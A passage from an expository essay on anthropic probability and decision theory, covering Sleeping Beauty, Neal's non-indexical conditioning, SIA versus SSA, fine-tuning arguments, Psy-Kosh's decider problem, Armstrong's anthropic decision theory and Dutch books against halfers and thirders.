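Pust's objection is related to the problem of old evidence, which Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Astronomers had known since 1859 that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Einstein completed his general theory of relativity in 1915, and it explained the difference, which physicists counted strongly in its favour. But by then they were already certain of the shift, so conditioning on it should have made no difference to anyone's opinion of the theory.

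The usual solution is to start from a prior that leaves out the known fact. One asks how strongly each theory would have led one to expect that fact, given everything else one knows, and then conditions on it. The order in which a person learned things doesn't matter. A doctor who heard about the positive test before finding out how common the disease is would still use the 2% prevalence as the prior and arrive at a 27% probability that the patient has the disease.

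For Mercury, the bracketed prior can be thought of as the opinion physicists would have had if they hadn't known about the shift. This doesn't work for one's own existence, since a person who didn't exist would have no opinions. There the prior has to be a more abstract measure of how strongly some information supports a hypothesis, whether or not anyone ever had only that information. Schwarz uses such probabilities for Beauty. The description of the experiment alone supports the four combinations of coin and day equally. Her being awake excludes heads-Tuesday, so her evidence supports heads to degree 1/3.

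Bracketing lets Beauty condition on being awake, but it doesn't determine which prior she should use. She never held the prior that gives 1/4 to each combination of coin result and day, because on Sunday she was certain that it was Sunday. A halfer could instead start from a prior that covers only wakings, with 1/2 for heads-Monday and 1/4 each for tails-Monday and tails-Tuesday. Conditioning on being awake would then leave these probabilities unchanged.

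### Neal's proposal

The statistician Radford Neal thinks both sides overlook some of Beauty's evidence. When she wakes up, she also sees, say, a fly crawl up the wall, and she has a certain heart rate and certain thoughts. Neal proposes that she condition on all of this, however irrelevant it looks. He calls this full non-indexical conditioning, where "non-indexical" means that the evidence must be stated without words such as "I", "now" or "today".

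Van Horn (2018), in *Sleeping Beauty Resolved?*, defends the proposal and explains the ban on "now". He argues that probability theory extends classical logic, which has no "now". Physicists do without the word by attaching a time and a place to each statement. On this view, "it is Monday" can't have a probability, but Beauty can condition on the fact that, at some waking during the experiment, she has exactly the experiences she is having.

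Let e be the chance that a given waking produces exactly this stream of experience. If the coin lands heads, she wakes once, so the chance that the stream occurs is e. If it lands tails, she wakes twice. Assuming that the two wakings are independent, the chance that neither produces the stream is (1 − e)², so the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − e)², or 2e − e². Heads and tails each have a prior of 1/2, so Bayes' theorem gives:

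P(heads | stream) = ½e / (½e + ½(2e − e²)) = 1 / (3 − e)

Ordinary experience is so detailed that e is tiny, and Beauty's probability for heads is barely more than 1/3. If every waking is exactly the same, e is 1 and her probability is 1/2. Van Horn illustrates the cases in between by supposing that Beauty is an AI whose only experience is a string of random 0s and 1s. Before any digits arrive, her probability for heads is 1/2. It falls to 2/5 after one digit and 4/11 after two, and gets closer to 1/3 with each further digit.

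The answer also depends on how much the two wakings differ. Suppose the researchers have a white marble and a black one, put one of them beside her bed on Monday, and replace it with the other if they wake her on Tuesday. The same stream then can't occur twice, so the chance that it occurs given tails is exactly 2e, and the probability of heads is exactly 1/3. If they make the two wakings identical with probability q and different otherwise, the probability of heads is 1/(3 − q). Van Horn concludes that any answer from 1/3 to 1/2 can be right, depending on details the usual story omits. He thinks halfers reason correctly but leave out some of Beauty's information, while thirders other than Neal reason badly but get nearly the right number.

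Neal gives another example, without memory loss. A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. If it lands tails, he will have one with each woman. If it lands heads, he will have only one, in whichever port a certain guidebook lists first. You are his child, you have never seen the guidebook, and you don't know whether you have a half-sibling. The chance that he would have a child in your port was 1/2 if the coin landed heads and 1 if it landed tails, so the probability that you are an only child is 1/3. Van Horn thinks this matches a version of Sleeping Beauty in which the two wakings can't be alike and, if the first coin lands heads, a second coin decides which day she wakes.

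The first digit in the string lowers Beauty's probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/5 whether it is a 0 or a 1. This is odd, because if she knows that her probability will be 2/5 either way, it is hard to see why it shouldn't be 2/5 already. This can happen because the things she might learn overlap. If the coin lands tails, there is an even chance that one waking starts with a 0 and the other with a 1, and then "some waking starts with a 0" and "some waking starts with a 1" are both true. As with the unmarked clock, the possible observations don't form a partition, so the usual proof that learning is worthwhile doesn't apply.

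A defender of Neal can say that Beauty should condition on the digit she saw, not on the weaker claim that she saw some digit. The requirement of total evidence implies this, but it doesn't settle whether "a 0 arrives first at some waking" fully describes what she saw.

A halfer can reach Neal's formula without mentioning flies or digits. In 2006 the philosopher Roger White described a version of the problem in which each planned waking has only a chance c of happening. If Beauty conditions on having woken at least once, the same calculation gives heads a probability of 1/(3 − c). Both the halfer and Neal condition on something happening at least once in the experiment, but Neal's event is more detailed. Thirders say 1/3 whatever c is, which White considered a problem for them.

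### "This planet" and "some planet"

In *Your existence is informative*, Katja Grace objects to evidence of the "at least once" kind. She supposes that you know how many planets there are and that your own has life, but not whether life forms easily. An associate of hers thought you should take the life on your planet into account by conditioning on "some planet has life".

When there are many planets, learning that some planet has life is very different from learning that this planet does. Suppose there are a hundred planets, and life forms on any given one with probability 0.9 if it forms easily and 0.1 if it doesn't. Each hypothesis starts with probability 1/2. Some planet is almost certain to have life either way, so learning that one does barely changes these probabilities. But the chance that a particular planet has life is nine times as high if life forms easily. If "this planet has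 life" is evidence about a particular planet, the probability that life forms easily should rise to 0.9.

One reply is that it isn't clear which planet "this planet" would be if things had gone differently, because nothing in the description tells the planets apart. We could stipulate that it refers to an inhabited planet in every possible world that has one. Then "this planet has life" would exclude only the worlds with no life, just as "some planet has life" does. Grace answers that under this stipulation you no longer know that you are on "this planet". If there are two planets, you might be on the other one, which has life only when both do. You therefore still have the extra information, but it is no longer contained in "this planet has life".

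Grace also uses an argument from Nick Bostrom, who wrote the standard book on anthropic reasoning. Suppose your thermometer reads 15 degrees. In a large enough universe, somebody gets a mistaken reading of 15 degrees whatever the real temperature is, so learning that someone observes this reading would tell you almost nothing about the temperature. Neal's method avoids this problem by adding details, such as the blue chipboard table the thermometer is lying on, until nobody else is likely to have the same experience. Grace finds it implausible that what you should think about the temperature depends on how much irrelevant detail you can see. The problem would also return in an even larger universe.

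This is a good argument against replacing "I observe" by "someone observes", but it doesn't establish SIA. Grace says in the discussion below her post that she isn't arguing for SIA in particular. Under SSA, you can also learn from your thermometer, because SSA treats you as a random member of a class of observers, most of whom have accurate readings. Under SSA, you probably can't learn anything from the fact that you exist.

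### "I exist" as evidence

The blog post *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* argues that SIA needs no special principle. If one hypothesis contains ten times as many people who might be you, it gives you ten times as many chances to exist. You do exist, so you should favour it by ten to one.

This assumes that you might not have existed even if someone else in exactly your situation had. A defender of SSA can condition on existing but deny this assumption. If you were bound to be one of the people in your situation as long as there were any, your existence was equally likely on both hypotheses. In the case of the coin and the ten rooms, SIA and SSA disagree about how likely your existence was given heads and given tails, not about whether you may use it as evidence.

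Some people doubt that being alive can be evidence at all. One of Grace's commenters pointed out that if you weren't alive, you wouldn't observe that you were dead, because you wouldn't observe anything. An example from John Leslie suggests that this doesn't matter. Fifty trained marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner could never have observed being dead, but still has excellent evidence that the marksmen meant to miss.

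The standard objection to SIA is Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possibilities down to two theories of the universe and are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. The first theory implies a trillion trillion observers, and the second a trillion trillion trillion. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells them not to bother, because the second theory is a trillion times more likely. If the physicists run the experiment anyway, and it favours the first theory by a million to one, the philosopher will still think the second theory a million times more likely.

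The philosopher has to count only observers who might be her. SIA wouldn't favour the larger universe if its additional observers could all tell that they weren't in her situation. But on many theories, a larger universe does contain more people with exactly our evidence, so this doesn't remove the problem.

Defenders of SIA reply that SSA leads to equally extreme conclusions. Suppose there will be either 100 billion humans or 100 trillion, and other evidence makes the larger number nine times as likely. You then find that you are among the first 100 billion. Under SSA, with all humans as the reference class, this was certain if the total is small and had a one in a thousand chance if it is large, so the probability of the small total jumps from 10% to about 99%. *SIA Is Just Being a Bayesian About the Fact That One Exists* argues that if archaeologists found overwhelming evidence that there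 had been vastly more Neanderthals than modern humans, someone who used SSA and counted Neanderthals in the class should reject that evidence, because if it were correct they would very likely have been a Neanderthal. The post also cites Joe Carlsmith's claim that many of the strangest consequences of SIA follow from arguments that are very hard to resist.

These replies show that SSA isn't a safe way to avoid the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, but they would show that her confidence is reasonable only if SIA and SSA were the only options. Neal's method is a third option, though it has its own problems with large universes.

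### Fine-tuning

So far, the demand for total evidence has mostly supported anthropic verdicts, but in the debate about fine-tuning, philosophers have used it to argue against one. Many physicists think life would have been impossible if certain constants of nature had been slightly different. Some conclude from this that there are probably many universes with different constants, since it would then be unsurprising that one of them permits life.

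In 1987, Ian Hacking compared a version of this argument to a gambler's mistake. A man walks into a room, sees someone roll a double six, and concludes that they must have been rolling for a long time. If he knew only that somebody had rolled a double six at some point that evening, this would be sensible, because the chance of at least one double six is 1/36 with a single roll and about 94% with a hundred. But he also knows that this particular roll was a double six, and the chance of that was 1/36 however many rolls came before it.

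Hacking applied the comparison to a theory in which universes follow one another in time. White extended it in 2000 to the argument for many universes in general. Suppose each universe has a one in a thousand chance of permitting life. "Some universe permits life" has a probability of 0.001 if there is one universe and about 0.63 if there are a thousand, so it strongly supports the larger number. "This universe permits life" has a probability of 0.001 in both cases, so it supports neither. It is also the stronger claim, because it entails that some universe permits life. White argues that since we know the stronger claim, the requirement of total evidence forbids conditioning on only the weaker one.

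A common reply to Hacking is that we could not have observed a universe without life. On this view, the man in his example shouldn't just walk in on the roll; the gamblers should call him in only after a double six. If they would have called him in after any double six, being called in is evidence of many rolls. White answers that we weren't in that man's position, because we weren't disembodied spirits waiting for some universe to become habitable so that we could live in it. He concludes that more universes would have given somebody more chances to exist without giving us any more.

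Someone who accepts SIA would deny this last step. On average, a thousand universes contain a thousand times as many people in our situation as one universe does, so SIA favours a thousand universes over one by a thousand to one. White and the defender of SIA both insist on using the strongest evidence available and think "some universe permits life" leaves something out. They reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about whether we could have existed in a different universe.

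Neil Manson and Michael Thrush objected in 2003 that White's reasoning proves too much. By the same argument, the existence of countless other planets would not help explain why this planet is habitable, yet many people think it does. White's defenders can reply that other planets explain why some planet is habitable, not why this one is. This seems right about explanation, but it doesn't settle whether our existence is evidence that there are many planets. That still depends on whether we could have lived on one of the others.

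### Schwarz's argument from accuracy

Schwarz agrees with thirders that Beauty's evidence supports heads to degree 1/3, but thinks she should give heads a probability of 1/2. He asks which change in her beliefs between Sunday and Monday would make them most accurate, as far as she can tell on Sunday. Greaves and Wallace had shown that in ordinary cases the best plan is to condition on what one learns. Beauty's case is different because she may lose information.

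If nobody were going to interfere with Sleeping Beauty's memory, the best plan would be for her to wake up certain that it is Monday and assign heads a probability of 1/2. Schwarz calls this steadfast halfing. But if the coin lands tails, the researchers will reset her mind, and she will wake on Tuesday with the same beliefs she had when she woke on Monday. If the plan made her certain that it was Monday, she would be badly mistaken on Tuesday. Schwarz argues that a plan for her beliefs should take both wakings into account.

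Let x be the probability that she gives to heads on waking, and measure inaccuracy by squared error. If the coin lands heads, her error is (1 − x)², and she makes it once. If it lands tails, her error is x², and she makes it twice. One can combine the two tails errors by averaging them or by adding them up:

Averaging: ½(1 − x)² + ½x², which is smallest when x = 1/2

Adding: ½(1 − x)² + x², which is smallest when x = 1/3

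Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton made a similar observation in 2005 and thought both calculations were defensible. Schwarz prefers averaging, and supports it with a case in which nobody loses memories. While Fred sleeps, a machine will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on a moon. If a fair coin lands tails, it will also build a second Fred on another moon. If Fred added, he would wake up assigning tails a probability of 2/3, although nothing unexpected had happened to him. Schwarz argues that ideally rational people who know they are rational don't foresee disagreeing with their future selves in this way. In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, people constantly split into several successors, so anyone who added would grow more and more confident in that interpretation simply by staying alive.

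This may not persuade a defender of SIA, since the growing confidence in many worlds is much like the presumptuous philosopher's confidence, which they have already accepted. Schwarz has a separate objection to adding accuracy scores. If the scores are positive, adding them implies that it is better to split into many people with very inaccurate beliefs than to remain one person with very accurate ones. If the scores are negative, it implies that it is better to remain one person with very inaccurate beliefs than to split into many people with accurate ones.

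In the version with the signal, Beauty wakes twice however the coin lands, and on Schwarz's own proposal averaging then gives heads 1/3 when no signal comes. So a woman in that experiment and a woman in the original one could have equally good evidence about the coin and be right to give heads different probabilities. Schwarz agrees that his proposal has this consequence, which is hard to accept. He thinks that what one should believe depends partly on what one believed before, and that this is the real subject of the dispute. Most arguments for 1/3 assume that present evidence alone should settle what Beauty believes when she wakes, or at least what she believes about the day. On the usual argument for 1/2, she should keep her opinion from Sunday unless something has happened to change it.

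If Schwarz is right, a rational person can assign a probability that her present evidence doesn't support. Beauty takes into account that she is awake, but her probability still differs from what her evidence supports because she follows the rule that makes her beliefs most accurate on average, given that she can't be sure of keeping the information she has.

### Whether the value of information explains the verdicts

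The value-of-information intuition may explain the appeal of anthropic verdicts. Anyone who thinks that ignoring a known fact can only do harm will want to condition on the strongest fact they know, such as "I am awake now" or "this universe permits life", and will distrust an answer that doesn't use it. This explanation is a reconstruction, and people who defend these verdicts usually argue for them differently.

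The nearest thing to it comes from Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory. In this theory, an agent follows the policy that was best by its prior. Dai has argued that conditioning must be justified by its role in decisions, and that this justification fails when people are uncertain who or where they are. His claim is about what could justify anthropic verdicts, not why people find them attractive. In a discussion under the post *torture vs dust vs the presumptuous philosopher*, he also suggested that strong intuitions for or against SIA have implications for what one should prefer in updateless decision theory.

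The way people argue about these cases fits the reconstruction quite well, because nearly everyone in the debate thinks their opponents have discarded information. Van Horn accuses halfers of omitting it. Grace makes the same complaint about "some planet has life", and White makes it about "some universe permits life". Schwarz accuses some thirders of making Beauty work out the day from scratch, as though her earlier beliefs no longer counted.

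But this also shows why the intuition can't be the whole explanation. If both sides claim to use everything they know, something else must account for their different answers. In Sleeping Beauty, the answer depends on what one takes her evidence to be and on the prior one starts from:

| What Beauty conditions on | Prior | Probability of heads |
|---|---|---|
| She wakes at least once | 1/2 for heads, 1/2 for tails | 1/2 |
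| This exact stream occurs at some waking | 1/2 for heads, 1/2 for tails | 1/(3 − e) |
| She is awake now | 1/4 for each combination of coin and day | 1/3 |
| She is awake now | 1/2 for heads-Monday, 1/4 for each tails day | 1/2 |

The requirement of total evidence can rule out the first row if Beauty knows something stronger than that she wakes at least once. It can't settle whether "she is awake now" is a proper piece of evidence, as thirders think, or a confusion about the word "now", as Van Horn thinks. It also gives no reason to prefer either of the priors in the last two rows, because both people condition on the same fact.

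Many of the arguments don't mention decisions. The argument from the missing signal and Schwarz's argument from accuracy are entirely about probabilities. DiGiovanni (2024) maintains in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* that SIA is justified independently of how well it guides action. Van Horn goes further and dismisses betting arguments as a distraction, because he thinks one can develop and justify probability theory without any theory of choice. If the right probability leads to bad bets, he says, the theory of choice is at fault.

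So the intuition may explain why people feel they must condition on being awake or on existing, but it doesn't explain why they arrive at 1/3, SIA or White's view of fine-tuning. A case in which an agent does worse by using a fact therefore wouldn't refute those verdicts by itself. It would remove one reason for insisting that the fact must count, but it wouldn't weaken the argument from the missing signal.

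## When one choice is made by many people or at many awakenings

Psy-Kosh, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, devised a problem in which ten people do worse if they act on an ordinary fact they have just learned. Nobody loses any memories, and nobody is unsure who they are or what day it is.

The ten people all want a certain charity to receive as much money as possible. An organiser puts them in separate rooms and tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she picks one of them at random to be a "decider". If it lands tails, she picks nine. She tells each person whether they are a decider, but not who else is, and asks every decider to answer "yea" or "nay". The charity then receives one of these amounts:

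| Answers | Heads (one decider) | Tails (nine deciders) |
|---|---|---|
| All yea | $100 | $1,000 |
| All nay | $700 | $700 |
| Mixed | cannot happen | $0 |

Suppose the ten people can agree on an answer before the coin toss. If deciders say yea, the charity receives ½ × $1,000 + ½ × $100 = $550 on average. If they say nay, it receives $700, so they should agree on nay.

One of them, Alice, then learns that she is a decider. The chance of this was 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads, so she updates her probability of tails to 0.9. For her, yea now has an expected value of 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 100 = $910, against $700 for nay. Every other decider can do the same calculation. If they all act on it, the charity receives $550 on average, $150 less than if they had ignored the fact that they were deciders.

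### Why the probability is right

The probability of 0.9 is correct. If the ten people played the game twenty times and the coin landed tails in ten of the games, Alice would expect to be a decider in nine of the ten tails games and one of the ten heads games. The coin would then have landed tails in nine of the ten games in which she was a decider.

The number also works well in a private bet. Suppose each decider can buy a ticket for $80 that pays her $100 if the coin landed tails. Before the toss, Alice's expected gain from planning to buy the ticket if she becomes a decider is ½ × (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80) = $5. A decider who still gave tails a probability of 1/2 would turn the ticket down and miss this gain.

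Now suppose an outside observer opens one of the ten doors at random and then chooses for the charity, with no one else voting. If she finds a decider, she should choose yea, and her estimate of $910 is right. If she finds someone who isn't a decider, the probability of tails is only 0.1 and yea is worth $190, so she should choose nay. Before she opens the door, this policy is worth ½ × 910 + ½ × 700 = $805. That is $105 more than the $700 from choosing nay without looking, as we would expect from Good's theorem.

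Alice has the same evidence as this observer, but she can't use it in the same way. The observer's policy leads to yea nine times in ten on tails and one time in ten on heads. If all ten people adopt the policy "say yea if you are a decider", the group's answer is yea every time, because the organiser always picks at least one decider and asks nobody else. So the group can't make its answer depend on the coin, even though each member learns something about it.

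If the observer's host knew who the deciders were and always led her to one of them, she would learn nothing by finding a decider. Tails would keep its probability of 1/2, and she should choose nay. Alice's case is different because she wasn't bound to be a decider. Some people still conclude that she should stay at 1/2, because whoever the deciders were, they were bound to be told so.

### Dividing the outcome among the deciders

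Alice mistakenly credits herself with the whole donation in her calculation. When the coin lands tails, nine people each credit themselves with the same $1,000.

Before the toss, each person has a 0.45 probability of being a decider on tails and a 0.05 probability of being one on heads. If everyone plans to say yea and counts the full donation whenever they are a decider, their ten estimates add up to 10 × (0.45 × 1,000 + 0.05 × 100) = $4,550, although the expected donation is only $550. For nay, the estimates add up to $3,500, although the charity will receive $700. These totals include the tails donation nine times and the heads donation once.

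Alice can correct this by dividing each donation by the number of deciders responsible for it. Yea is then worth 0.9 × 1,000/9 + 0.1 × 100 = $110 to her, and nay is worth 0.9 × 700/9 + 0.1 × 700 = $140. These values are in the same ratio as the group's values before the toss, $550 and $700, so they rank the options the same way.

The agreement isn't a coincidence. Let N be the number of people, n(s) the number of deciders in state s, and U(a, s) the donation if they all choose a in that state. A randomly picked person is a decider in state s with probability n(s)/N, so conditioning multiplies the prior probability of s by n(s). Dividing the donation by n(s) cancels this out:

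Σₛ P(s | decider) × U(a, s)/n(s) = Σₛ P(s) U(a, s) / (expected number of deciders)

Here the expected number of deciders is 5, so we divide 550 and 700 by 5 to get 110 and 140. Good's theorem needed no such correction because its proof allows only one choice in each state, whereas the tails state here contains nine.

Alice would be right to count the whole amount if each decider were paid separately and they didn't have to agree. Suppose each decider who says yea receives $1,000 on tails or $100 on heads, and each who says nay receives $700. Alice's probability for tails is still 0.9, but she can now actually expect $910 from saying yea and $700 from saying nay. Before the toss, planning to say yea is worth $455 to her and planning to say nay $350, so her plan matches her later choice.

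One might still ask why Alice should count herself responsible for exactly a ninth of the donation, since her answer doesn't cause a ninth of it. If the coin landed tails and the other eight deciders all gave the same answer, hers determines whether the charity gets anything.

Under CDT, she should hold the others' answers fixed. If she is sure they would all say yea, then yea is worth $910 and nay $70, because on tails her nay would spoil the agreement. If she is sure they would all say nay, yea is worth $10 and nay $700. If she thinks there is a probability p that they would all say yea, and that otherwise they would all say nay, she should say yea when p is above about 0.45. So CDT can recommend either answer, depending on what she expects the others to say.

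Under EDT, she can treat her answer as evidence about theirs. If she is sure that they reason as she does, she compares $910 with $700 and says yea. EDT therefore leads her to the worse answer even though her probability is right. When she divides the donation, she departs from both theories to recover the ranking of the group's policies. Recovering that ranking is a good reason to divide the donation when the deciders share a goal and will answer alike. But "responsibility" is then a name for an accounting method, and she can't determine her share of it from the effects of her answer.

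### The green rooms

Psy-Kosh was responding to a puzzle that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky posted in 2009. In Yudkowsky's version, an experimenter makes twenty copies of you. If a coin lands heads, eighteen wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. If it lands tails, two wake in green rooms and eighteen in red. The experimenter asks the copies in green rooms whether he should pay $1 to everyone in a green room and take $3 from everyone in a red room.

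If they agree, the copies together gain 18 − 6 = $12 on heads and lose 54 − 2 = $52 on tails, so the deal's expected value beforehand is −$20. A copy who wakes in a green room gives heads a probability of 0.9 and values the deal at 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 52 = $5.60. Dividing each total by the number of people in green rooms makes the value negative again: 0.9 × 12/18 − 0.1 × 52/2 = −$2.

Yudkowsky presented this as a possible reason to reject anthropic updating. Psy-Kosh pointed out that the same conflict appears if the copies are replaced with twenty ordinary people who each draw a marble from a bucket. The bucket contains either eighteen green marbles and two red ones or the reverse, and everyone who draws green gets a vote. Nobody denies that a person who draws a green marble should become more confident that the bucket is mostly green, so an argument from the green rooms against anthropic probabilities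 would count equally against updating on the color of a marble.

The green rooms can cause a different problem if each copy cares only about her own money. Once a copy sees that her room is green, she has every reason to agree, since she will certainly gain $1. Before she woke, she would have wanted everyone to refuse, because she might have ended up in a red room. Her preference for the group changed because she learned that she would gain from the deal. She isn't counting anything twice, so dividing the total wouldn't help.

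### Choosing without anthropic probabilities

In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2017) tries to find the right decision without settling the right probability. The agents' attitudes to one another are central to his theory. An agent who follows it gives each world the probability an outsider would give it, then asks which joint decision is best, given how her decision is linked to the others' decisions.

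Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the agents' possible joint decisions, such as "we will all give the same answer". A linking is self-confirming if believing it leads the agents to make decisions that satisfy it. Identical agents who believe that they will all answer alike will do so. If they believed that their answers would differ, they would still reason in the same way and answer alike, so "our answers will differ" isn't self-confirming. Armstrong's agents accept a self-confirming linking with anyone who would accept it too, and then maximise expected utility using the outsider's probabilities.

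In Psy-Kosh's problem, the deciders would assume that their answers match, compare an expected $550 for yea at even odds with $700 for nay, and say nay. An updateless agent reaches the same answer by the same calculation, because nay is the best policy judged by the prior probabilities. Someone who conditions on being a decider and divides responsibility among the deciders also says nay, but she keeps the 0.9 probability and changes how much of the outcome she counts as hers.

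The three methods still differ. Updateless reasoning doesn't require other deciders. In counterfactual mugging, only one person ever chooses, so there is nothing to divide, but the best policy judged by the prior can differ from the best act after seeing the coin. Armstrong calls his theory the anthropic version of updateless decision theory. He adds an account of what the agents want for one another, and uses it to explain why Sleeping Beauty's bets vary.

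Suppose Beauty starts from an even chance of heads and tails, and at each waking she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If all her winnings go to a single cause, a plan to buy at price x is worth ½ × 2(1 − x) − ½x = 1 − 3x/2, so she should pay up to 2/3, as we would expect a thirder to. If she cares instead about the average gain per waking, the same probabilities make the plan worth ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she should pay up to 1/2.

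The average also depends on whom she includes. If she averages over herself at each waking and ten bystanders who never get a coupon, the most she should pay rises to about 0.65. As the number of bystanders grows, it approaches 2/3. Armstrong compares this with a well-known difficulty for SSA, which is that enlarging the reference class changes the probabilities.

Selfishness is hard to define in these cases. Suppose an experimenter creates one person on heads and two on tails. A selfish person might give no weight to a heads world in which only the other person exists. Her coupon is then worth −x/4 + (1 − x)/2, and she should pay up to 2/3. Or she might regard whoever exists on heads as herself, because that person would be psychologically identical to her. The coupon is then worth −x/2 + (1 − x)/2, and she should pay up to 1/2.

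Armstrong concludes that probability is the wrong tool for these problems. His calculations support only the weaker conclusion that we can't infer Beauty's probability for heads from the price she would pay. A thirder can agree that the price depends on what Beauty cares about and still think there is a right answer to how likely heads is. Armstrong claims less for agents who aren't identical, since they may first have to bargain over how to share the gains from cooperating. He says his theory lets them secure certain gains, but he doesn't claim that it is the ideal theory for them.

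### A bet at every waking

The mistake of counting an outcome once for each decider can also arise when the deciders are one person at different times. Suppose that at every waking someone offers Beauty a bet that wins her $4 if the coin landed tails and loses her $10 if it landed heads. If she always accepts, she wins $8 on tails, because she bets twice, and loses $10 on heads. By her Sunday probabilities, the policy is worth ½ × 8 − ½ × 10 = −$1, so she should plan to refuse.

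Whether she refuses the bet on waking depends on her probability for heads and her decision theory. Under CDT, she counts only today's bet, since accepting now has no effect on what she does at the other waking. Under EDT, she treats accepting now as evidence that she also accepts at the other waking, so she counts the bets at both tails wakings.

The table gives the value of accepting in each case. It also includes a second bet that wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails.

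| | Wins 4 on tails, loses 10 on heads | Wins 10 on heads, loses 10 on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, judged on Sunday | −1 | −5 |
| CDT thirder | −0.67 | −3.33 |
| EDT halfer | −1 | −5 |
| EDT thirder | +2 | −10 |
| CDT halfer | −3 | 0 |

The EDT thirder accepts the first bet. She gives tails a probability of 2/3 because tails contains two wakings, and then counts the winnings from both wakings as results of her choice. The CDT halfer makes the opposite error. She gives tails no extra weight for the second waking and ignores the second bet, so she would accept the bet in the last column for any small bonus.

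If a bet pays h on heads and t at each tails waking, the policy of accepting it at every waking has an expected value of h/2 + t. The EDT halfer's estimate equals this value, and the CDT thirder's estimate is h/3 + 2t/3, which is two-thirds of it. The two estimates always have the same sign, so the two agents accept and refuse the same bets. Armstrong therefore says that one can't infer either Beauty's probability or her theory of choice from what she does.

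The blog post *Beauty and the Bets* explains how halfers and thirders can arrive at the same bets. An expected payoff is a probability multiplied by a utility, and the second tails waking can be counted in either one. Halfers and thirders who do this consistently will both bet on heads only if it pays at least twice as much as tails when the bet at every waking counts, or at least as much as tails when only one bet per experiment counts. The post concludes that betting odds are a poor guide to probabilities, and argues that halfers handle some bets more easily.

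In the post's main example, which it credits to Michael Titelbaum, Beauty's room is red on one day and blue on the other, in random order. Suppose she can stake $3 to win $2 on tails, and only one bet per experiment counts. Betting at every waking is worth ½ × 2 − ½ × 3 = −$0.50. Betting only when the room is red is worth ½ × 2 − ¼ × 3 = +$0.25, because she is certain to see red at one of the two wakings if the coin landed tails, but sees it only half the time if it landed heads.

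According to the post, thirders miss this because they consider the colour irrelevant to the coin. A commenter objects that thirders can adopt the same policy, which seems right. A thirder who won't bet in a blue room knows that only a bet in a red room counts. She values it at 2/3 × 2 − 1/3 × 3 = +$0.33 and accepts. The colour helps because it lets her act differently at her two wakings. The deciders in Psy-Kosh's problem had no comparable way to make their choices differ.

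### Dutch books against Beauty

Philosophers often test beliefs by asking whether a bookmaker could exploit someone who holds them. A Dutch book is a set of bets that someone would accept individually but that together are certain to lose her money. If the bookmaker offers the bets at different times, the set is called a diachronic Dutch book.

Hitchcock (2004), also titled *Beauty and the Bets*, used a set of bets that guarantees a loss to argue that Beauty should be a thirder. Leaving out the small bonuses that make each bet attractive, Beauty is offered a bet on Sunday that wins $15 on tails and loses $15 on heads. At each waking, she is offered the bet in the last column of the table, which wins $10 on heads and loses $10 on tails. A halfer who judges each bet separately accepts them all. On heads, she loses $15 and wins $10. On tails, she wins $15 and loses $10 twice. Either way, she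 ends up $5 poorer.

Frank Arntzenius had already suggested that this kind of argument depends on one's theory of choice, and R. A. Briggs developed the point in 2010. According to *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026), Briggs noted that Hitchcock's bets guarantee Beauty a loss only if she is both a halfer and a causal decision theorist. A halfer who follows EDT values the waking bet at −$5 and refuses it.

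Halfers may therefore want to adopt EDT, but they need a reason other than avoiding a Dutch book. *Sleeping Beauty, Dutch Books and Newcomb's Problem* considers a bet that a halfer values at −$10 under EDT. It objects that this is only the bet's value as news, and holds that rational decisions should maximise expected causal utility instead. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defends the halfer by arguing that CDT doesn't suit the problem. Because the two sides disagree about whether CDT is suitable, Hitchcock's bets can't establish the thirder's answer without a separate defence of CDT.

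Briggs also gave a Dutch book against thirders who follow EDT, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* sets out. The Sunday bet wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails. The waking bet, offered at each awakening, loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails, again with small bonuses. The EDT thirder values the waking bet at 1/3 × −20 + 2/3 × 10, which is zero before the bonus, so she accepts. On heads she wins $15 and loses $20, and on tails she loses $15 and wins $5 twice, so she loses about $5 either way.

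Together, the two Dutch books suggest that halfers should follow EDT and thirders should follow CDT. For more general games, *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) similarly pairs EDT with a generalised form of double halving, and CDT with a generalised form of thirding.

*A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) describes a variant in which this division fails, because EDT leads to a sure loss for both halfers and thirders. The argument requires that Beauty's choice be evidence of what she does at other awakenings where her information is different but "symmetric".

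This can happen with the red and blue rooms. Suppose Beauty finds herself in a red room, and the $4 and $10 bet is available at every waking. A halfer who conditions on "the room is red at some waking" lowers her probability for heads to 1/3, as in Van Horn's example of the white and black marbles. If she thinks she would reason the same way in a blue room, she also counts the bet she would accept there, so she values accepting at +$2, like the EDT thirder. She would value it the same way in a blue room. A Sunday bet that wins $9 on heads and loses $8.50 on tails also looks good to her, but if she takes both bets, she loses $1 on heads and 50 cents on tails.

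A halfer who follows Lewis would still give heads 1/2 in the red room, so this pair of bets couldn't be used to exploit her. According to *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, a 2024 paper by Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer contains a different set of bets that can be used to exploit EDT agents who reason as she does.

Psy-Kosh's deciders are in the same situation as Beauty in the coloured rooms. Alice knows that Alice is a decider, and Bob knows that Bob is one. Their evidence differs, but they reason from it in parallel. Refusing to count "I am awake" as evidence, as halfers do, doesn't protect a group of evidential decision theorists here, because each of them has learned an ordinary fact about who is a decider.

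Oesterheld and Conitzer also have a positive result. As DiGiovanni understands it, EDT without anthropic updating does best, as judged by the prior, if two conditions hold. The people who make the same choice as the agent must be exactly those who have the same evidence, and she must care about their payoffs as much as her own. The coloured rooms violate the first condition because people with different evidence make the same choice, and the selfish copies in the green rooms violate the second.

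### Staking a share of one's wealth

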